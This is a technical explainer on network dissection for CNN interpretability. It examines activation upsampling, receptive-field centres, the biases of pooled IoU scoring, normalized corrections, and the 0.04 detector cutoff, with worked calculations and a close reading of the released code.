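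The table shows the method's average scores on 512 units in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with ADE20K photographs as probe images and labels drawn by people. For precision and recall, a pixel is marked if its activation is in the range.

| Activation range | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.352 | 0.369 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.322 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.276 | 0.148 |
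| 4 | 0.083 | 0.226 | 0.139 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.183 | 0.137 |

The lowest activation range has the highest IoU, about three times that of the highest range. When a segmentation model produced the labels, average IoU also fell, from 0.215 in the lowest range to 0.065 in the highest.

Weak activations usually cover much more of an image than strong ones, and a large mask can overlap a common concept such as "wall" or "sky" even if the unit's activity is largely unrelated to it. IoU scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a unit's weak or strong activations represent a concept better.

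*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that for some activation ranges, most units received the same labels, often combinations of colours and background concepts. Such labels don't help to distinguish one unit from another. The study describes activations in these ranges as "unspecialized", meaning that they can't be linked to a specific behaviour and matter less than the others.

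The 2024 study also tested whether the network relies only on the highest activations. Masking the narrow top range changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the ranges found by clustering, though it should have changed them much more if only the highest activations mattered. The lower activations therefore affect the output, which is a reason not to ignore them completely. Each weak activation may still matter less than a strong one, since a lower range may reach the same total effect through many more map locations.

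## Enlarging the activation map to fit the image

Broden's labels are on a much finer grid than the activation maps. A conv5 map in AlexNet has 169 values per image, while the label grids for Broden's largest images have 36,864 (192 × 192). Bau and colleagues therefore enlarge each map before applying the activation threshold. Enlarging a map affects the score because it determines the outline of the activation mask, but it adds no information about what the unit responds to.

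### Bilinear interpolation

Bilinear interpolation estimates a value at a point between four known values by averaging them, giving more weight to the closer ones. Suppose four neighbouring locations in an activation map have the values 8 (top left), 4 (top right), 2 (bottom left) and 0 (bottom right). Calculating the value a quarter of the way across and halfway down takes three steps.

1. Go a quarter of the way along the top edge, from 8 towards 4, which gives 7.
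2. Go a quarter of the way along the bottom edge, from 2 towards 0, which gives 1.5.
3. Go halfway from 7 to 1.5, which gives 4.25.

Doing this at every quarter step turns the four values into 25.

| Distance down | 0 across | ¼ across | ½ across | ¾ across | 1 across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| ¼ | 6.5 | 5.625 | 4.75 | 3.875 | 3 |
| ½ | 5 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2 |
| ¾ | 3.5 | 2.875 | 2.25 | 1.625 | 1 |
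| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a threshold of 4.5, only one of the four original values passes, but eight of the 25 values in the enlarged map do. They form a patch around the top left corner that extends further right than down, because the 4 on the right is closer to the threshold than the 2 below.

A bilinearly interpolated value can never be higher than the highest of the four values around it, so a unit's mask for an image is empty if its highest activation in that image is below T_k. Bicubic interpolation fits smooth curves through the values, and these curves can rise above the highest value. The code that Bau and colleagues released includes a bicubic function and another that spreads each value with a Gaussian blur, but the scoring program uses only the bilinear function.

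### Anchoring values at the centres of receptive fields

Interpolation needs a position in the image for each value in the original activation map. Bau and colleagues put each value at the centre of its receptive field. This fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that pixels near the centre have the most influence on the unit.

The file upsample.py calculates the centres from each layer's kernel size, stride (how far the kernel moves at a time) and padding (the border of zeros added around the layer's input). It tracks three numbers, all in image pixels: the step between neighbouring map locations, the size of the receptive field, and the offset, where the first receptive field begins. For the input image, the step and size are 1 and the offset is 0. Each convolutional or pooling layer changes them as follows.

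- Add (kernel size − 1) × step to the size.
- Subtract padding × step from the offset.
- Multiply the step by the stride.

The centre of the first field is the offset plus half the size, rounded down. For the standard AlexNet, the numbers are:

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Padding | Step | Size | Offset | First centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 19 | 0 | 9 |
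| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 51 | −16 | 9 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 67 | −16 | 17 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 99 | −32 | 17 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 131 | −48 | 17 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 163 | −64 | 17 |

The 13 columns of a conv5 map are centred on pixels 17, 33, 49 and so on to 209, in an image whose pixels run from 0 to 226. The first column's receptive field starts 64 pixels to the left of the image, but its centre is inside.

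Where a network has branches that join again, as in GoogLeNet and ResNet, the code follows the branch with the largest receptive field.

General-purpose resizing functions stretch the map to fit the image, regardless of the network's structure. The documentation for easycv, a computer-vision library, describes two ways to do this. One aligns the centres of the corner pixels, which would put AlexNet's first column at pixel 0 and its last at 226. The other treats pixels as squares and aligns their outer corners, which would put the first column at about pixel 8 and the last at about 218. All three methods agree at pixel 113, the middle of the image. Near the edges, the two stretching methods would place masks 9 to 17 pixels too far out, compared with the 16 pixels between columns.

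### How large a mask one strong activation produces

An isolated peak shows how enlargement changes the size of a mask. Suppose that a unit has an activation of v at one location and 0 at all the locations around it. At a distance of x steps horizontally and y steps vertically from the peak, the enlarged map has the value

v(1 − x)(1 − y),

and it falls to 0 one step away in either direction. Let t = T_k / v, the threshold as a fraction of the peak's height. A pixel is in the mask if (1 − x)(1 − y) is greater than t.

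To find the area, take the quarter of the mask below and to the right of the peak, and write a = 1 − x and b = 1 − y. For a given a, b has to be between t/a and 1, which is a strip of length 1 − t/a. Adding up the strips from a = t to a = 1 gives 1 − t + t ln t, where ln is the natural logarithm. The whole mask has four such quarters, so its area is

4(1 − t + t ln t)

grid cells, where one cell is a square with sides one step long.

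The table compares this area with the result of the Gaussian function in upsample.py, for a step of 16 pixels. The last column shows the share of all pixels that a unit in VGG-16's last convolutional layer would mark if its top 0.5% of activations were all isolated peaks of equal height, away from the image edges.

| Height of peak | t | Bilinear area (cells) | Gaussian area (cells) | Share of pixels marked (bilinear) |
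|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 × T_k | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04% |
| 2 × T_k | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.31% |
| 4 × T_k | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0.88 | 0.81% |
| 10 × T_k | 0.1 | 2.68 | 3.61 | 1.34% |

A peak covers exactly one cell's area in the mask only if it is about 2.6 times as high as the threshold. The Gaussian blur lowers peaks as it spreads them out, so it would remove isolated peaks lower than about three times the threshold. A unit with many small peaks of moderate height would then have an empty mask.

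The effect is weaker for clustered activations. A 3×3 block of locations, all at twice the threshold and surrounded by zeros, produces a mask of 8.6 cells, close to the original 9. When the activations are at ten times the threshold, the mask grows to 13.9 cells, or about 1.5 per location, compared with 2.7 for an isolated peak.

Peaks at the edge of the image get larger masks. In AlexNet, the outermost centres lie about one step in from each side of the image, and the interpolation routine fills this margin with the nearest value. An isolated peak at twice the threshold covers 0.61 cells in the middle of the image, about 1.3 at an edge and about 2.2 in a corner. A unit that often responds near the borders of photographs, perhaps to sky or floors, would get a somewhat larger mask for the same number of active locations.

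### Small parts and thin objects

In a 13×13 map, each location represents 1/169 of the image, or about 0.6%. In the 7×7 maps of ResNet-152's last convolutional layer, it represents 1/49, or about 2%. Many object parts are smaller than a single location. For example, a 10×10-pixel door handle covers about 0.2% of a 224×224-pixel image.

Suppose a unit responds to every such handle with one isolated peak, centred exactly on the handle, and to nothing else. Its IoU with "handle" would then depend on the network's step and the height of the peak.

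| Height of peak | IoU with a step of 16 pixels (VGG-16) | IoU with a step of 32 pixels (ResNet-152) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × T_k | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 4 × T_k | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 10 × T_k | 0.15 | 0.036 |

The unit finds every handle and makes no false detections, but in the last case its IoU falls below the 0.04 cutoff, so it doesn't count as a detector. A stronger response also lowers the score, because the mask spreads further beyond the handle.

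Thin objects have the same problem across their width. Suppose a lamp post 8 pixels wide runs down the image along a column of map locations that all have the same activation. If that activation is twice the threshold T_k, the mask is one step wide, so the IoU is about 8/16 = 0.50 in VGG-16 and 8/32 = 0.25 in ResNet-152. The mask is as thin as the post only if the activation is only slightly above the threshold, about 1.14 T_k in ResNet-152.

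Because a ResNet's activation map is coarser than a VGG's, a ResNet unit can score lower than a VGG unit for a small part even if both respond to it equally reliably. Large objects such as beds and buildings cover many cells, so a mask that spills over their edges by part of a cell lowers the score much less.

### Differences between versions of the code

The exact calculation of centres reads the layer settings from a network file for Caffe, the software that Bau and colleagues used first. The wrapper for PyTorch networks in the same release approximates the centres instead. It divides the input width by the map width to get the step between centres, and puts the first centre half a step from the edge of the image.

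For a 224-pixel image and a 7×7 map, the approximation gives a step of 32 and centres at pixels 16, 48 and so on up to 208. One of the example scripts applies the wrapper to a ResNet-18. The exact rule, applied to that network's layer settings, puts the centres at 0, 32 and so on up to 192, so the approximation moves every mask 16 pixels to the right and 16 down.

If the unit responds most to the centre of its receptive field, this shift lowers the IoU of an otherwise perfect mask from 1 to 0.39 for a 64-pixel square object, and to 0.62 for a 128-pixel one. The same network could therefore get different scores, and perhaps different names for some units, depending on which rule the code uses.

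Both routes enlarge the maps to the resolution of the label grid. The code rounds the ratio of image width to label width to a whole number, then divides the centres and step by that number, dropping any remainder. When the labels are half the image's width, the code places conv5's first centre, at image pixel 17, at label pixel 8 instead of 8.5.

In the code for *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a segmentation network predicts the labels, so they don't depend on the grids stored in Broden. The threshold comes from the enlarged maps, so the height and isolation of a unit's peaks don't affect the total share of pixels above it. A larger area above the threshold around one peak still leaves less of that share for the others, and a coarse map still can't outline a thin object.

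Enlarging the maps also takes a lot of computation. The original code interpolates each unit's map separately for each image, which means about 16.2 million interpolations for the 256 units of conv5. It could skip every map whose highest value is at or below T_k without changing any mask, since bilinear interpolation can't produce a value above the map's maximum. According to its instructions, the original code takes about 40 minutes for conv5 of AlexNet and generates about 1.5 GB of intermediate files.

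In January 2018, the group released NetDissect-Lite, a shorter PyTorch version that they described as much faster. They reported running times of about 30 minutes for a ResNet-18 and two hours for a DenseNet-161. The 40-minute figure is for a different network, so comparing it with these times doesn't measure the speedup on the same task.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. The values at any one position in these lists form a grid that can serve as an activation map. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives a 14×14 grid, the same size as the maps in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, so the calculations for isolated peaks and small parts also apply to this grid.

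Receptive-field anchoring doesn't carry over to transformers. Attention lets each patch take in information from all the others, so after one attention layer every patch's receptive field is the whole image. The original rule would therefore put all 196 values at the centre of the image. The obvious alternative is to put each value at the centre of its own patch, as the PyTorch wrapper's approximation would. This assumes that a patch's numbers mostly describe that patch, which attention doesn't guarantee.

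Newer methods replace bilinear interpolation with a trained network. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the output of any large pretrained image encoder to any resolution, using the original image as a guide so that edges in the enlarged map follow the edges of objects. The paper reports consistent improvements on tasks such as semantic segmentation and depth estimation, but those tasks don't include naming units.

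In network dissection, an image-guided method could raise the scores of units that respond to small parts and thin objects, but it would also change what the score measures. If a unit responded vaguely to the middle of a dog and the enlargement network extended this response to the dog's outline, the unit's high IoU with "dog" would be partly due to the network. Bilinear interpolation doesn't use the image, so it can't improve a unit's score in this way.

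## Scoring a unit by intersection over union

Network dissection compares a unit's activation masks with a concept's label masks using a single number, their IoU. The IoU depends on how well the unit detects the concept and on how much of the images the concept covers.

### The formula

For unit k and concept c, Bau and colleagues define the score as

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

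where M_k(x) is the unit's activation mask for image x, L_c(x) is the concept's label mask, and the bars count pixels. Each sum runs over all the images, and the division happens once, at the end.

This differs from averaging the IoUs of individual images. Suppose there are three images of 10,000 pixels each. The first is a close-up of a dog, the second shows a dog in the distance, and the third shows a cat and no dog. Unit A marks half of the close-up dog, none of the distant one, and 300 pixels of the cat. Unit B marks all of the distant dog and nothing else.

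| Image | Dog pixels | A: in both masks | A: in either mask | A: IoU | B: in both masks | B: in either mask | B: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Distant dog | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Sum | 4,100 | 2,000 | 4,400 | 0.45 | 100 | 4,100 | 0.024 |

Network dissection uses the bottom row, so A scores 0.45 for "dog" and B scores 0.024, below the cutoff of 0.04. Averaging the per-image scores would reverse the ranking, with 0.17 for A and 0.50 for B, if the cat image, where B's score is 0/0, is left out.

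With pooled sums, the close-up counts as much as 40 distant dogs, so a concept's score mostly reflects the images where it is large. The pooled score also weights false alarms in proportion to their size. In a mean of per-image scores, one wrongly marked pixel in the cat image would lower a unit's score as much as marking the whole image, because the score for that image would be 0 either way.

The code that Bau and colleagues released doesn't build the union. It adds up the unit's marked pixels (a), the concept's pixels (g) and the pixels they share (i), and computes

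IoU = i / (a + g − i).

Subtracting i corrects for counting the shared pixels twice. The results file lists a, g and i for each unit's best concept in each category, so a user can calculate precision (i/a) and recall (i/g) without rerunning the analysis.

### Which images count

The sums cover only images with at least one label in the concept's category. In the code, this rule affects only a, because the concept's own pixels and the shared pixels always lie in such images. The rule excludes the unit's activity in all other images.

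The score for a texture leaves out a unit's activity on images without texture labels, which can be most of its activity. Suppose a unit's mask covers an area equal to 317 full images, as the 0.5% threshold implies. Of that area, 24 images' worth falls on photographs labelled "striped", 6 on other texture photographs, and 287 on street scenes, animals and furniture from the other datasets. Only the 30 on texture photographs count, and there are 140 striped photographs, so the unit's score for "striped" is 24/(140 + 30 − 24), or about 0.16. If all of Broden counted, it would be 24/(140 + 317 − 24), or about 0.055.

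The higher score is fair if the other 287 images' worth of activity was on fences, zebras and blinds. If it was on dogs, 90% of the unit's mask covers something else, and the unit can still be called a stripe detector. Its IoU with "dog" would then be compared with the 0.16, but if the activity was on something Broden has no label for, there would be no IoU to compare.

If an image has at least one label in a category, all its pixels count, and the unlabelled ones count as pixels without the concept. For example, suppose a unit marks 400 pixels of labelled wood, 100 pixels of labelled metal and 500 pixels of unlabelled wooden floor in photographs with material labels. Its precision for "wood" is 40%, but would be 80% if the unlabelled pixels were left out. The code has a setting that tallies the counts needed to leave them out, but it is off, with only a comment that the approach "does not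 work that well".

The method names a unit after the concept with the highest IoU across all six categories, so it compares scores computed on different sets of images. A texture with a score of 0.16, computed on at most about 6,580 images, would be chosen over an object with a score of 0.12, even though false positives had many more chances to lower the object's score.

### The highest possible score and the score of a random mask

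Let m be the mask share, the fraction of the counted pixels that the unit marks, and p the concept share, the fraction that the concept covers. If i is now the fraction that both cover, the score is i/(m + p − i). This rises as i rises, and i can't be larger than the smaller of m and p. The highest possible IoU is therefore

min(m, p) / max(m, p).

A unit can reach an IoU of 1 only if its mask and the concept cover the same area. If the concept is four times as large as the mask, the best possible score is 0.25, even if every pixel in the mask belongs to the concept.

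A mask placed at random covers the same fraction of the concept as of everything else, so on average i = mp and the score is

mp / (m + p − mp).

This is never higher than m. Dividing both by m leaves p/(m + p − mp), and the denominator is at least p, because m − mp can't be negative. Across the whole of Broden, m is about 0.005, because the activation threshold keeps the top 0.5% of activations. A random mask therefore scores at most about 0.005, an eighth of the cutoff. (This is an average for one concept. The method keeps the best of 1,197 concepts, so a unit that responds to nothing in particular will usually end up with a somewhat higher score.)

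With m = 0.005, the highest possible score exceeds 0.04 only if p is between 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.0002 and 0.005/0.04 = 0.125, so no unit can be a detector for a concept that covers less than 0.02% or more than 12.5% of the counted pixels, however well it responds to that concept.

### What a score of 0.04 requires

Precision P is i/m and recall R is i/p, so dividing the union by the overlap gives

1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1.

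An IoU of 0.04 requires 1/P + 1/R = 26, where P is precision and R is recall. A unit with perfect precision reaches this IoU at 4% recall, and a unit with equal precision and recall needs about 7.7% of each.

Precision and recall can't vary independently, because m and p fix their ratio. If the concept covers 18 times as many pixels as the mask, precision is 18 times recall. The table shows the limits and requirements for each concept share when m is 0.005.

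| Concept share | Highest possible IoU | IoU of a random mask | Precision needed for 0.04 | Recall needed for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 4.6% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 19% | 4.8% |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 0.0048 | 74% | 4.1% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% | 4% |

The same cutoff therefore requires very different precision depending on how many pixels a concept covers. For a concept that covers 0.1% of the pixels, a detector can pass even if roughly 95% of the pixels it marks are wrong, though its precision is still 46 times that of a random mask. For a concept that covers 9.1%, roughly three quarters of the marked pixels must be correct, which is only eight times the precision of a random mask.

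Bau and colleagues describe IoU as an objective confidence score that is "comparable across networks". A concept covers the same share of pixels whichever network is being tested, so differences in concept share don't affect a comparison of two networks' scores for "dog". They do affect a comparison of one unit's scores for "dog" and "red", and a unit's name is chosen by comparing its scores for different concepts.

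### The limits in each category

Every pixel in Broden has exactly one of eleven colour labels, so the average colour covers 1/11, or about 9%, of all pixels. A unit that marks 0.5% of pixels, all of them in an average colour, scores 0.005/0.091, or about 0.055. Colours cover different areas, so the highest possible score varies. If grey covered 20% of the pixels, no unit could score above 0.025 for it, while a unit could score 1 for purple if purple covered 0.5%. Among equally good colour detectors, those for uncommon colours therefore score higher.

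A unit with tall, isolated peaks has a larger mask share. For a VGG-16 unit whose peaks are all ten times the threshold, the share is 1.34%, which raises the IoU limit for an average colour from 0.055 to about 0.15.

At most about a tenth of Broden's images have texture labels. If no image had two textures, the average texture would cover 1/47, or 2.1%, of those images' pixels. A unit's mask can cover anywhere from none to about 4.8% of those pixels.

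| | Mask share 0.5% | Mask share 4.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible IoU | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| IoU of a random mask | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Precision needed for 0.04 | 20% | 5.5% |
| Precision needed, compared with chance | 9.5 times | 2.6 times |

A unit that responds to any patterned surface filling the frame, as in many texture photographs, would be in the right-hand column. A mild preference for one texture would be enough to make it a detector for that texture, while a unit with a stronger preference but a more ordinary mask share might miss the cutoff. A completely random mask would still fail, because even with a mask share of 4.8%, its IoU would pass 0.04 only for a texture that covered about 19% of the texture images.

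An average scene has 38 images. If a unit's mask completely covered them and its remaining area, equal to 279 images, fell on other photographs with scene labels, its IoU would be 38/317, or 0.12. If that remaining area fell on photographs without scene labels, its IoU would be 1.

Broden includes concepts with as few as ten images. If a unit's whole mask fell on photographs with scene labels, a scene with ten images could score at most 10/317, or about 0.03. The scene would then be in the vocabulary, but no unit could be named after it.

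The same reasoning gives a minimum size for objects and parts. If a unit's whole mask falls on images with object labels, an object needs a total area of at least 317/25, or about 12.7 full images, for the unit to reach an IoU of 0.04. An average object appears in 491 images, so it has to cover about 2.6% of each image on average. An average part appears in 854 images and has to cover about 1.5%. A door handle that covers 0.2% of each image would have to appear in more than 6,000 images.

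These limits would hold even if activation maps were as fine as the images.

### How the score reacts to wrong labels

A useful score should fall if the labels get worse. One way to check this is to take a unit that detects a concept well, then damage the labels by either deleting a random half of the concept's labelled area or adding an equal area of wrongly labelled pixels at random.

The table does this for three concepts, with a mask share of 0.5% for each. The unit for the rare concept marks the whole concept. The unit for the medium concept has 60% precision and 60% recall, and the unit for the common concept has 90% precision.

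| Concept share | Original IoU | Half of the labels deleted | Area doubled with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (rare) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.091 |
| 0.5% (medium) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9% (common) | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.025 |

For the medium concept, either kind of damage lowers the score by about 40%. For the common concept, deleting half of the labels makes almost no difference. The mask is so much smaller than the concept's area that the union nearly equals that area, so IoU is close to recall, and deleting labels at random doesn't change recall. For the rare concept, the union nearly equals the mask, so IoU behaves like precision and the wrong labels barely change it.

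This matters because Broden's labels have gaps. If half of the pixels a person would call "grey" had some other colour label, a grey detector's measured precision would fall from 90% to 45%, but its IoU would barely change.

### Correcting for the size of the region

Some later work corrects IoU for the size of the labelled region. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) proposes normalized region accuracy (NRA), which is computed for one image and one concept at a time.

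1. Mark the top n% of the pixels in the map being tested, and compute the IoU with the concept's label mask.
2. Repeat for many values of n, plot IoU against n, and take the area under the curve (AUC).
3. Compute the same area for an ideal map, which ranks every pixel of the concept above all the others, and for a random map.
4. Calculate NRA = (AUC − AUC of the random map) / (AUC of the ideal map − AUC of the random map).

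An NRA of 1 means the map is as good as possible, and 0 means it is no better than random. The formulas for the highest possible score and the random score show why the correction is needed. If n runs evenly from 0 to 100%, the areas are as follows.

| Share of the image that the concept covers | AUC, random map | AUC, ideal map |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 10% | 0.083 | 0.280 |
| 50% | 0.307 | 0.597 |

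A random map for a concept that fills half of the image gets a higher AUC than a perfect map for a concept that fills a tenth of it. An AUC of 0.20 would be fairly good for the smaller concept (NRA 0.59) but worse than random for the larger one (NRA −0.37).

The same correction can be applied to network dissection's single threshold by measuring where a unit's IoU falls between the random score and the highest possible score. Suppose two units both score 0.045, one for an average colour and one for an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels. The colour unit is 80% of the way from the random score to the highest possible score and the object unit is 4% of the way, although network dissection treats them as equally good detectors.

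Kuroki and Yamasaki used NRA to evaluate their method, which represents a concept by a weighted combination of many activation maps. They compared it with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, two methods that match a concept to single units using a model trained on images and text. The test used Broden's images without the scene and texture labels, which have no pixel masks. These are the results for a ResNet-50, taking the best of each method's top four candidates.

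| Method | NRA, objects | NRA, parts | NRA, colours | NRA, materials | Share of cases with NRA above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.327 | 0.265 | 0.393 | 0.350 | 20% |
| WWW | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.296 | 0.265 | 11% |
| CE-FAM | 0.459 | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.375 | 25% |

CLIP-Dissect's single units did best on colours, whereas in network dissection even a perfect detector for an average colour barely passes the cutoff. This suggests that low IoU scores for colours reflect how much of the images colours cover more than how well units detect them. The evidence is indirect, because CLIP-Dissect chooses its units differently and NRA uses many thresholds.

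Kuroki and Yamasaki proposed both the measure and CE-FAM, the method it favours, which is a reason for some caution. They also report that the methods differ less when the AUC isn't normalised. But for a ResNet-18 tested on another dataset, ImageNet-S, CLIP-Dissect scored higher, with an NRA of 0.563 compared with 0.492 for CE-FAM.

Unlike the pooled IoU, NRA does not penalize a unit for responding to images without the concept. For such an image, the ideal and random areas are both zero, so the formula has no value. If a unit finds every dog and also responds to every cat, its score would not drop because of the photographs that show only cats.

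### Precision, recall and the pointing game

Another option is to report other measures alongside IoU. In their work on combinations of concepts, La Rosa and Gilpin also report recall, which they call detection accuracy, and precision, which they call activation coverage.

These can explain why the average scores for the highest range of activations in the ResNet-18 depended on where the labels came from, which IoU alone does not explain.

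| Source of labels | IoU | Activation coverage (precision) | Detection accuracy (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.070 | 0.183 | 0.137 |
| Segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary | 0.065 | 0.213 | 0.109 |
| Segmentation model with an open vocabulary | 0.079 | 0.214 | 0.139 |

Going by IoU, the fixed-vocabulary labels are slightly worse than the human ones. The other two columns show that the units' masks matched the fixed-vocabulary labels more precisely but covered less of them. (The formula that links precision, recall and IoU doesn't hold exactly for these rows, because each number is an average over 512 units.)

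In network dissection, precision and recall would distinguish units that have the same IoU. For example, two units whose masks each cover 0.5% of the pixels can both have an IoU of 0.04. If the first unit's concept covers 0.1% of the pixels, the unit has 4.6% precision and 23% recall, so it finds a fair part of a rare concept but responds mostly to other things. If the second unit's concept covers 2% of the pixels, the unit has 19% precision and 4.8% recall, so it responds more selectively but finds only a small part of a common concept.

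The energy-based pointing game, an older test for heat maps, uses no threshold and measures how much of a map's total activation lies inside the labelled region. Kuroki and Yamasaki object that it ignores how much of the region the map covers, so a map with all its activation on a dog's nose would get a perfect score for "dog". The score also depends on the region's size, since a map with even activation everywhere scores exactly the region's share of the image. This dependence on size may partly explain why CLIP-Dissect's average on Broden was 0.197 for objects and only 0.060 for parts.

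### The limit of 2,048 counts per image

The scores also depend on how the code stores its counts. A full table of the number of pixels that each of conv5's 256 units shares with each of the 1,197 concepts in each of Broden's 63,305 images would have about 19.4 billion entries and take up about 78 GB. Almost all the entries would be zero, so Bau and colleagues instead store a list for each image, with room for 2,048 records that each hold a unit, a concept and a number of pixels. The file for all the images is about 1.6 GB.

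This space holds three kinds of count: the pixels that each unit and concept have in common, the total pixels each unit marks in the image, and the total pixels each concept covers. Suppose a photograph has 15 concepts and 128 of conv5's units are active in it, each overlapping five of the concepts. The image needs 128 × 5 + 128 + 15 = 783 records, which fit easily.

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units. If 400 of them were active in the same photograph, the image would need 400 × 5 + 400 + 15 = 2,415 records, and 367 of them would be lost. If every unit were active, their totals alone would fill the list.

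Losing a shared count lowers a score, while losing a unit's total or a concept's total raises it. The code describes the limit as the number of "top label counts", which suggests that it keeps only the largest counts. If so, the code would usually drop shared counts first, because the area a unit and a concept share can't be larger than either total. The most likely error is then a slightly low score for small parts and thin objects in wide layers, where the coarse activation maps already lower the scores.

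The script's "tallydepth" option changes the limit. Doubling the limit to 4,096 would double the file size to about 3.1 GB. Running a wide layer at both limits would show whether any unit's name depends on the limit.

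## The 0.04 cutoff and whether people agree with the labels

Bau and colleagues keep only the highest of a unit's 1,197 IoU scores, call the unit a detector if that score is above 0.04, and summarize a layer by its number of unique detectors.

Neither the conference paper nor the journal paper gives a reason for choosing 0.04. The cutoff is low enough that a unit can pass with precision and recall of about 8% each, so its label can describe it badly. The researchers asked people to judge how often this happens.

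### Detectors and unique detectors

In their workshop paper, Zhou and colleagues counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of four networks.

| Network | Trained on | Units in the layer | Object detectors | Unique object detectors | Detectors per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
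| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |

Of the networks trained on ImageNet, the ResNet has about 17.5 times as many object detectors as the AlexNet but only 3.6 times as many unique ones, because about 11 of its units share each label. The ResNet's layer is also eight times as wide. Object detectors make up 42% of its units, compared with 19% for the AlexNet, but unique detectors make up only 3.7%, compared with 8.2%.

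The two counts can also rank training datasets differently. The workshop paper concludes that, for a given architecture, training on Places produces more object detectors than training on ImageNet. This is true of AlexNet by either count. The ResNet trained on Places has more unique detectors than the one trained on ImageNet, but 84 fewer detectors in total. Dogs were the most common object among detectors in the ImageNet networks, and each extra dog detector raises the total without adding a concept.

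Zhou and colleagues use the number of unique detectors as their main measure because it better reflects the range of concepts in a layer. They find the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG ranks first when this count is divided by the number of units.

They also warn that the measure might favour large networks, and their experiment with wider layers supports this. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units. Scene accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening conv5 further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. Part of the gap between AlexNet and ResNet may therefore come from width alone. The random starting weights mattered much less, since AlexNets trained from different ones had similar numbers of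 detectors on both counts.

Having many detectors for an object doesn't mean they fit it well. In ResNet-152, the correlation between the number of detectors for an object and their average IoU was only 0.08.

### How the released script counts

The results file stores each unit's best concept in each of the six categories, and the summary script that Bau and colleagues released compares all six scores with 0.04, not just the highest. A unit that passes for both "grass" and "green" therefore counts as both an object detector and a colour detector.

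Suppose a layer has three units with these scores, and all their other scores are below 0.04.

| Unit | Best object | Best texture | Best colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | grass, 0.08 | below 0.04 | green, 0.05 |
| B | grass, 0.07 | below 0.04 | below 0.04 |
| C | building, 0.05 | grid, 0.12 | below 0.04 |

Under the published rule, the layer has three detectors and two unique detectors, "grass" and "grid". The script counts two unique objects, one unique texture and one unique colour, for a total of four.

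The script also miscalculates the layer's total number of unique detectors. It adds up the six categories' ordinary detector counts instead of their unique counts, so in this example it would report 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 unique detectors in a layer with three units. A disabled part of the same line adds the unique counts, which was probably the intended calculation.

The mistake doesn't affect the chart that compares all the networks, because the script that draws it adds the six unique counts instead of using the faulty total. In the example, that sum is four, still twice the number under the published rule. The chart uses saved results for the networks in the conference paper. If Bau and colleagues made that file with the same script, the chart's totals include some units' second-choice names. The released script for histograms also counts any unit whose best object score passes the cutoff, so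 some of the ResNet's 858 object detectors may match a texture or a colour better than any object.

### Scores near the cutoff

MIT CSAIL, where Bau and Zhou developed the method, published the best concept and score for each of the 384 units in conv3 of an AlexNet. Of these units, 101 pass the 0.04 cutoff, and together they cover 38 concepts.

The passing scores range from 0.04 to 0.22, but most are near the bottom. The list rounds scores to two decimals, and 44 of the 101 detectors are listed at 0.04 or 0.05. Only 13 are listed at 0.10 or higher. Another 23 units are listed at 0.04, but their unrounded scores are just below the cutoff. For example, unit 100 is a detector for "bus" and unit 291 is not a detector for "bicycle", though both are listed at 0.04.

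Readers can use the list to recount the layer at other cutoffs. Every cutoff in the table except 0.04 lies halfway between two rounded scores, so rounding doesn't affect the counts.

| Cutoff | Detectors | Unique detectors | Textures among the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 181 | 57 | 49% |
| 0.035 | 124 | 42 | 55% |
| 0.04 | 101 | 38 | 56% |
| 0.045 | 84 | 33 | 60% |
| 0.055 | 57 | 27 | 67% |
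| 0.095 | 13 | 9 | 100% |

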